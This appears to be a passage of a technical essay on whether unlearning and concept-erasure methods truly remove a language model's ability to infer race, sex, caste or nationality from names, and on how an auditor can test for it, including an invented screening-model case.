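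A model can score 50% on StereoSet by strongly preferring the stereotype in half of the pairs and its opposite in the other half, so the score doesn't show that the model is neutral about each sentence. The method also pushes the score toward 50% directly by swapping the forget and retain sets for any type of bias whose score is below 50%. The main experiments don't test whether the model can still infer which group a name suggests, or whether further training would bring the stereotypes back.

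Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, first train a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtract the original weights from the copy's to get a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta_0$. Subtracting $\tau$ from the original weights should make the model less biased. As in the work of Liu and colleagues, the target is what the model associates with a group, not its ability to recognize the group.

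### Why an inference is harder to unlearn than a fact

A forget set can contain a single fact, such as a date of birth, but a model can infer ethnic groups even from names that aren't in the set. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) attributes this to pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, in which full names appear alongside ethnic, religious and national labels. Models should therefore be able to classify even names too rare for the US Census Bureau's tables, which include only names that occur at least 100 times. The same approach worked for tribes in Uganda without any training examples.

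The inference also depends on information that developers want the model to keep. Learning Russian includes learning that "-ovich" forms a patronymic, a name taken from the father's. Removing every way to connect Petrovich with Slavic countries would damage the model's Russian.

A model can also infer nationality from a name by recalling famous people with similar names. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), a model receives a name and recalls up to eight famous people with the same or a similar one, such as the politician Kakuei Tanaka for the surname Tanaka. It then predicts the most common nationality among them. This method was right 81.7% of the time across 99 nationalities, compared with 77.6% for the best direct prompt in Inoshita's other study. The model was instructed to use this method, so the experiment doesn't show that models normally do. However, a model trained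 to forget which surnames are Japanese could still infer nationality this way unless it also forgot the nationalities of famous people with those surnames.

### Retraining as a test of unlearning

Unlearning may remove information from the weights or only make it harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the information is gone when

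$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the weights and the answer. It is zero when a different answer would not have predictably changed the weights after unlearning.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They used Llama 3 8B and sets of 785 unrelated facts. One set covered the years of major twentieth-century events. They first applied unlearning to all 785 facts in a set, then retrained the model on 628 and tested it on the remaining 157.

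Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so the 628 facts can't teach the other 157. If the model gets those right after retraining, the answers must have been in the weights all along. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

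For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, the model largely recovered the forgotten years.

Facts that the model had learned in a short extra round of training were easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which is where models learn about real names. For invented people's birth years, the recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with wrong answers, but it stayed high with RMU. Guessing among the four answer choices would be right 25% of the time, so a rate below 35% is little evidence that the knowledge remains.

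People can also reverse unlearning by accident. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. An employer who fine-tuned a purchased model on job descriptions might unknowingly restore an association the model had unlearned.

### Methods that resist retraining

Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning mainly changes a model's activations along a few dominant directions, which many texts share and along which activations vary most. Retraining quickly reverses these changes, often undoing more than 90% of them. Changes along the many minor directions last longer.

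The researchers therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which they call minor component unlearning (MCU). They combine it with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), a similar step that Sondej and Yang (2025) designed to keep unlearning from affecting features that many texts share. The table shows accuracy on the years of historical events. MLP Breaking makes MLP outputs on the forget set as different as possible from the original ones, and MMLU is the academic exam described earlier.

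| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The last method kept the model's accuracy near chance even after retraining, and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.3 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement over plain RMU.

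This success may not extend to names. Both CIR and MCU change what is specific to one fact, such as the year of a battle, and leave alone what many texts share. The inference from "-ovich" to Slavic origin probably depends on the shared representations of languages and places that these methods are designed to protect.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, has removed whole abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean. They first tried to remove the Korean by training the model to imitate one that had never seen Korean text. The two models' outputs came to match almost perfectly, but when the researchers then taught both models Korean, the imitator learned it much faster because its weights had retained something that didn't show in its outputs.

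A new model with random weights, trained on the same outputs, copied the behavior but not the hidden ability, and learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The method also worked in a more realistic test, where the teacher was a bilingual model that had unlearned Korean by one of the standard methods.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

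$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, which makes the unlearning last longer but the repair take more computation. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained only on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It did less well on Gemma 2 2B, a larger pretrained model, where it lowered MMLU scores by almost 5% and gave a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect they repaired that model with too little data.

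Inferring ethnicity from a name is more like knowing Korean than knowing a date, because it is an ability that extends to new cases. But Korean is much easier to separate from English than ethnicity is from the rest of what a model knows about names. A new model trained on a teacher's outputs learns whatever those outputs reveal. If the teacher still writes that a character called Petrovich grew up in Moscow, the new model can learn the connection from that.

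Developers can also keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed biomedical material this way. A model with 1.8 billion weights that had been unlearned with RMU needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining data to regain the knowledge as a model trained on data with individual tokens removed. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during pretraining makes a model more resistant to later retraining than filtering alone does. For names, though, the material to filter would include most biographies, news reports and family histories.

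### Attribute unlearning in other systems

Researchers have directly addressed inferred attributes in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Such a system learns a list of numbers for each user, called an embedding, from the user's past choices. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) notes that an attacker can predict gender, race and age from these embeddings even if the training data never included them. *LEGO* (2025) explains that retraining from scratch wouldn't help, because the training data has no record of the attribute to delete.

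The 2023 method adjusts the trained system with a two-part loss. One part makes the embeddings of different groups, such as men and women, hard to tell apart, and the other discourages large changes that would make the recommendations worse. A follow-up, *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024), found that matching the groups' whole embedding distributions protected users better than a common alternative, training the recommender against an attacker from the start. It also notes that unlearning an attribute usually makes recommendations less accurate.

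A recommender's embeddings are a fixed table, so a developer can change every user's entry once and check the result, but a language model has no such table of people.

Text classifiers are a closer comparison because, like language models, they compute new activations for each input. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) trains small sets of weight changes for BERT, affecting as little as 1% of its weights, to remove gender or age from the activations. The researchers froze the model and trained a new probe to measure how much of the attribute remained. This kind of check, also used for concept erasure, doesn't show whether further training of the model itself would restore the attribute.

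Work on larger models has mostly treated attributes as recorded facts. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) tries to make models that read both images and text forget one detail about a person while keeping the others. Its method reduced accuracy on the targeted details from 14.5% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the same people's other details rose from 25.3% to 29.8%. With older methods, models tended to forget both kinds of detail or neither. A model that forgets someone's recorded religion could still infer it from the person's name.

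### Testing the unlearning of names

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to lose the ability to infer race, religion or caste from names and then tried to bring the ability back. The work on facts suggests that standard unlearning would probably hide the inference rather than remove it, since it only hides even isolated facts that a model learned in pretraining. That work also suggests testing names in several scripts, because in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English also passed the forgetting test in Spanish and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

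Deeb and Roger's test needs changes before it can apply to names. They exclude abilities such as coding, because practicing some examples of an ability teaches the rest. Names that share a visible pattern have the same problem. If an auditor retrains a model on Petrovich and Ivanovich and it then recognizes Nikolaevich, the model may have learned the pattern from the first two names.

The test could still work for surnames with arbitrary associations. Learning which caste group the surname Paswan suggests in Bihar reveals little about an unrelated surname. An auditor could retrain the model on part of a list of such surnames and test it on the rest. The auditor should also do this with a model that was never trained on the surnames, to check that the first part of the list doesn't help predict the second. Deeb and Roger ran this check with their invented birth years, and the model that had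 never been trained on them scored at most 31.2%.

For names with a pattern, an auditor would have to measure how quickly the model regains the ability to make the inference, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean. This requires comparing it with a model that knows the relevant languages but never learned what names suggest about people, and training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce one.

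## Testing whether the inference is gone or hidden

A removal method can pass the test it was designed for and still leave the attribute easy to recover. Four people with two activations each are enough to show this. Group A's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0). Linear erasure works by making the groups' means equal, so it has nothing to remove here, and the activations already satisfy linear guardedness. But the product of a person's two activations still reveals their group, because it is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B.

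A language model could easily exploit this. Suppose that its next MLP has neurons that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Two of them are enough, because

$$\max(0,\, x + y) + \max(0,\, -x - y)$$

equals 2 for group A and 0 for group B. After one more layer, any linear probe could read the attribute.

### Fixes that passed their own tests

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) met this problem in practice years before LEACE. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, they trained small networks to judge the sentiment of tweets or to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. Alongside each network they trained an adversary, a classifier that predicted the author's race, sex or age from the network's activations, and they trained the network to make those predictions fail. By the end of training, the adversary was right about 50% of the time, no better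 than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets.

| Network's task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sex and age, adversarial training had removed very little, although the adversary's own score suggested complete success, because the network had learned to defeat only that adversary. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no variant worked well in every setting. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. The tweets that new classifiers consistently got right tended to contain rarer words, perhaps because the network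 had seen too few examples to remove the information from them. A fix could miss rare names for the same reason, so an auditor should include some in the test.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. One sets each neutral word's value along a gender direction to zero. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can discard. Gonen and Goldberg had a program sort the 1,000 words with the strongest male or female leanings in the original embeddings into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. The clusters still matched the original leanings for 92.5% of words after zeroing and 85.6% in the retrained embeddings. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words correctly predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time after zeroing and 96.5% of the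 time in the retrained embeddings.

Both methods had left most relationships among words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These experiments recovered the stereotypes attached to words and did not infer any person's sex. But a résumé classifier could still learn to score one cluster of words above the other, and so favor men without using any explicitly male word.

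### When a fix creates the bias

Probes can also mislead people who are trying to remove an inference. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for sex may rely partly on profession, even when the activations contain a perfect signal of sex. In an invented example, the first activation represents profession (positive for librarians, negative for plumbers) and the second represents sex (positive for women, negative for men).

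| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Female librarians | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male librarians | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female plumbers | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male plumbers | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second number alone identifies everyone's sex, but training tends to favor the boundary with the widest margin. A probe that adds the two numbers has a margin of 1.41, compared with 1 for a probe that uses only the second. Removing the direction used by the adding probe, (1, 1), produces the right-hand column.

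Before the removal, a model that scores applicants for a library job by the first number would give every librarian a 1. Afterwards, it would give male librarians a 2 and female librarians a 0, so the removal would make a fair model unfair. Training the probe on librarians alone would have avoided this, because profession can't help distinguish men from women when they all have the same one.

Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in real classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the attribute, so that it had no reason to use the attribute, then applied iterative nullspace projection. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the attribute was correlated with the task. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore doesn't prove that a classifier had been using the attribute. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on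 a classifier that ignores the attribute, to check that the classifier still ignores it afterwards.

They also propose a spuriousness score for tasks with known right answers:

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f}{\mathrm{Acc}_*} \right|.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the accuracy of the classifier under test, and $\mathrm{Acc}_*$ is the accuracy of one that ignores sex. Both are measured only on people who don't fit the correlation, here male librarians and female plumbers. If $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is 72% and $\mathrm{Acc}_*$ is 90%, the score is 0.2. A classifier that ignored sex would score about 0.

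### Chest X-rays and language models in 2026

Real activations can behave much like the artificial counterexample at the start. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), LEACE erased sex, race and age from the activations of models that read chest X-rays. The table shows how well new probes could still identify patients' sex and race, measured by AUC.

| Model | Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
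|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |

A nonlinear probe could identify sex from RAD-DINO almost as well after erasure as before. Linear probes also still scored above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers fitted LEACE on single images and ran the probes on each patient's average.

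Erasure still affected diagnoses. Before erasure, classifiers built on BiomedCLIP wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often among those under 40 than among those in the largest age group. Afterwards, the gap was 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and a nonlinear probe could still predict age fairly well (0.692, against 0.561 for BiomedCLIP). For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed.

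Language models show the same weakness. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasure methods on BERT's activations for tweets and biographies. Even after the best of these was applied, nonlinear probes predicted race or sex 8 to 14 points above chance. Their own method brought the probes close to chance, but often made the activations less useful for other tasks.

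The latest comparable result comes from the nonlinear eraser that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026. Always guessing "male" would be right for 53.7% of the biographies they tested. After erasure with BERT, probes identified sex about 56% of the time, and classifiers still predicted profession about 74% of the time. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were about 63% and 81%, so sex remained clearly readable at that setting. A separate classifier can use the eraser's output, but the rest of the language model can't, so the result doesn't show that a working chatbot can lose the attribute this way.

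### Six tests

After a fix, an attribute can be in one of three states. It is removed if the model has no more information about it than a model that never had the ability to infer it. It is present but unused if probes can read it but the model's decisions don't depend on it. It is hidden and recoverable if the fix passes its own tests but the ability to infer it, or its effect on decisions, returns under modest changes. Six tests, ordered roughly from least to most effort, help distinguish these states.

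Start with a fresh linear probe. The auditor trains it after the fix, on people whose records the developer didn't use. He and colleagues note that a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, because the method guarantees it, so that score says nothing about new applicants. The auditor should also test within each job. If 80% of one group and 20% of another are nurses, knowing only who is a nurse gives an AUC of

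$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|0.8 - 0.2|}{2} = 0.8,$$

so a probe that scores 0.8 across all jobs may be reading nothing but profession. It may also be reading more than that, which only a test within one job can reveal.

The probe should predict the attribute in as much detail as the records allow. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports that removing the distinction between patients over and under 60 from a medical image model left their exact age partly readable. A probe could still explain 19% of the variation in age, down from 65%. Likewise, removing the category "Scheduled Caste" might leave individual castes readable. If the probe can't predict the detailed attribute, that rules out a simple direction that the fix missed.

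The next step is a nonlinear probe, which checks for patterns like the product of two activations. Simai and colleagues use five hidden layers, train each probe from three random starts and keep the highest score. They warn that the small one-layer networks common in earlier work understate what remains. Even so, no set of probes can rule out every possible pattern.

The auditor then repeats both probes at every later layer. When Simai and colleagues steered text, they edited the last layer because later attention partly undoes an earlier edit by bringing in information from positions the edit didn't touch. Other components can also seem to compensate when researchers switch one off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these components were already counteracting the missing signal, and that their effect only becomes visible once that signal is gone. In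 either case, an edit that passes at one layer may still fail at the output. Passing at every layer rules out a later return of the information, at least in forms the probes can read.

Multiple-choice questions can't replace these probes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a model can fail every such question after unlearning while a decoder trained on its activations still produces the answers.

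An auditor can test the fix on a kind of identifier the developer didn't use, to see whether it covers the inference or only the examples used to build it. If the developer worked with names, the auditor removes them and trains new probes on colleges, addresses or hobbies. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that open models still recovered the intended ethnic group from other parts of résumés about 76% of the time when names were removed and the listed languages were held constant.

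None of these four tests shows whether decisions depend on the attribute, so the auditor also needs swap audits in contexts the developer didn't use, including different jobs, employer descriptions and acceptance rates. A narrow interval around zero in each context rules out a sizable average effect there, but not effects in other contexts or effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

The last test is brief retraining, which Deeb and Roger used to show that standard unlearning had mostly hidden facts rather than removed them. For names, the auditor needs two runs. In the first, the auditor uses the comparison described earlier to check whether the treated model learns to label names faster than a model that never had the ability. In the second, the auditor trains the model on the employer's ordinary documents and repeats the swap audit, because unrelated training can accidentally undo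 a fix. The auditor can skip both runs for edits to the activations, since deleting the added code restores the original model.

Some of what survives unlearning may be in a model's token embeddings. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) found that most erasure methods focus on MLPs and miss what the embeddings hold. Adding embedding edits to existing methods reduced the accuracy that models regained in retraining by up to 33%. This could matter a lot for a name such as Imani if it is a single token with its own embedding.

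### An invented case

Suppose a vendor sells the Atlanta employer a screening model with 32 layers and claims to have trained race out of the weights. Its evidence is that a linear probe at layer 20 can no longer predict race from names. The auditor has both the original and the treated weights. The vendor also supplies a control model, which few real auditors could get, trained from scratch on text in which random codes replaced every personal name and college. All figures are invented. Half the people in each test are Black and half are white, so guessing scores 50%.

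| Test | Original model | Treated model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on names, layer 20 | 92% | 51% | 60% |
| Nonlinear probe on names, layer 20 | 94% | 78% | 63% |
| Linear probe on names, layer 28 | 93% | 75% | 61% |
| Linear probe on colleges, layer 28 | 88% | 84% | 51% |
| Naming race after retraining on 200 other names | 94% | 90% | 64% |

The treatment has not removed the model's inference of race, although the vendor's claim about layer 20 is true. The treated model scores below the control at that layer, which is suspicious because even a model that had learned nothing about names would retain some information about their spelling. The nonlinear probe predicts race far better than spelling can explain, and by layer 28 a linear probe can predict it too. The treatment has also hardly affected the inference from colleges.

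The swap audits look much better. White-named applicants had a 4.1-point advantage in the original model and have a 0.2-point advantage in the treated model, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The gap is about as small for promotions, for loans and when the auditor swaps colleges. An auditor who stopped here would classify the inference as "present but unused".

Retraining changes that verdict. After training on 200 labeled names, the treated model classifies 90% of the remaining names correctly, compared with 64% for the control after the same training. More seriously for the employer, a short round of training on its own job descriptions, none of which mentions race, brings the gap back to 3.2 points (2.4 to 4.0). The inference is therefore hidden and recoverable. We could fairly have called it "present but unused" if the gap had stayed near zero after that training, and "removed" only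 if the treated model had matched the control on every test in the table and on swap audits.

### When the probe learns the attribute itself

The vendor could object that the inference comes from the nonlinear probe rather than the model. Given enough labeled names, a flexible enough probe might learn which spellings are common in which group.

The objection is sound in principle, and research on image classifiers shows how much it can matter. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) considers a model trained without any pictures from one class. The model never labels that class correctly, but a linear probe on its activations still recognizes the class with substantial accuracy, because features learned from other pictures are useful for it too. A good probe score after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the model retained anything from the data it was meant to forget.

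Comparison with a control model is the best way to tell whether a probe found the inference in the model or learned it from the labeled names. In the invented case, the nonlinear probe had the same design and the same labeled names for both models, so its own learning can't explain why it scored 78% on one and 63% on the other. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly compares image classifiers treated with seven unlearning methods to the original model and to one retrained without the class to be forgotten. Several methods reduced the model's accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe could still recover the class well.

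Without a control model, an auditor can use the spelling and random-label checks described earlier, or probe a network with random weights. The auditor can also limit the probe by penalizing large weights more heavily. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) did this, which lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.07 at every layer, but the same layer still scored highest. If the probe had only been fitting noise, that pattern would probably have changed.

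How powerful a probe should be also depends on what happens to the activations next. If an edit is made at layer 20 of 32, the model has twelve more layers to process what remains, so a probe with five hidden layers is a fair test. After the last layer, the model only computes a weighted sum for each possible token, so a linear probe is closer to what it can use. Someone who obtains a copy of the activations can train any probe they like, regardless of the layer.

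### When present but unused is good enough

A model can contain information that has very little influence on its output. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral 7B to predict how groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats had answered survey questions. The arrangement of the groups inside the model partly matched their real differences of opinion, but replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. The predictions should have changed more, because the groups' real answers differed. Copying activations between prompts still revealed a clear effect for one combination of traits, so a small average effect can hide cases where the model does use the information.

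For an employer that controls its own model, it is usually good enough for the inference to be present but unused, because the aim is a fair decision and the model keeps its knowledge of names for legitimate tasks. Kumar and colleagues likewise suggest that constraining predictions may be a better-defined goal than cleaning activations when fair decisions matter most. The employer still has to repeat the swap audits after each change to the system.

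An applicant such as Imani Washington can accept it too, if her only concern is the hiring decision. She has more reason to object if the employer stores the activations or passes them to another company, which could train its own probe on them. Hospitals that share activations in place of X-rays face the same problem. In a case that He and colleagues study, a recipient using the activations to look for collapsed lungs could also learn which patients had a chest tube, and so who had undergone an invasive treatment. The recipient could learn this even though the hospital's own diagnoses ignore the tube.

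A promise that the model contains the inference but doesn't use it is also too weak when a company releases the model's weights, because customers will retrain the model and use it for decisions the company never tested.
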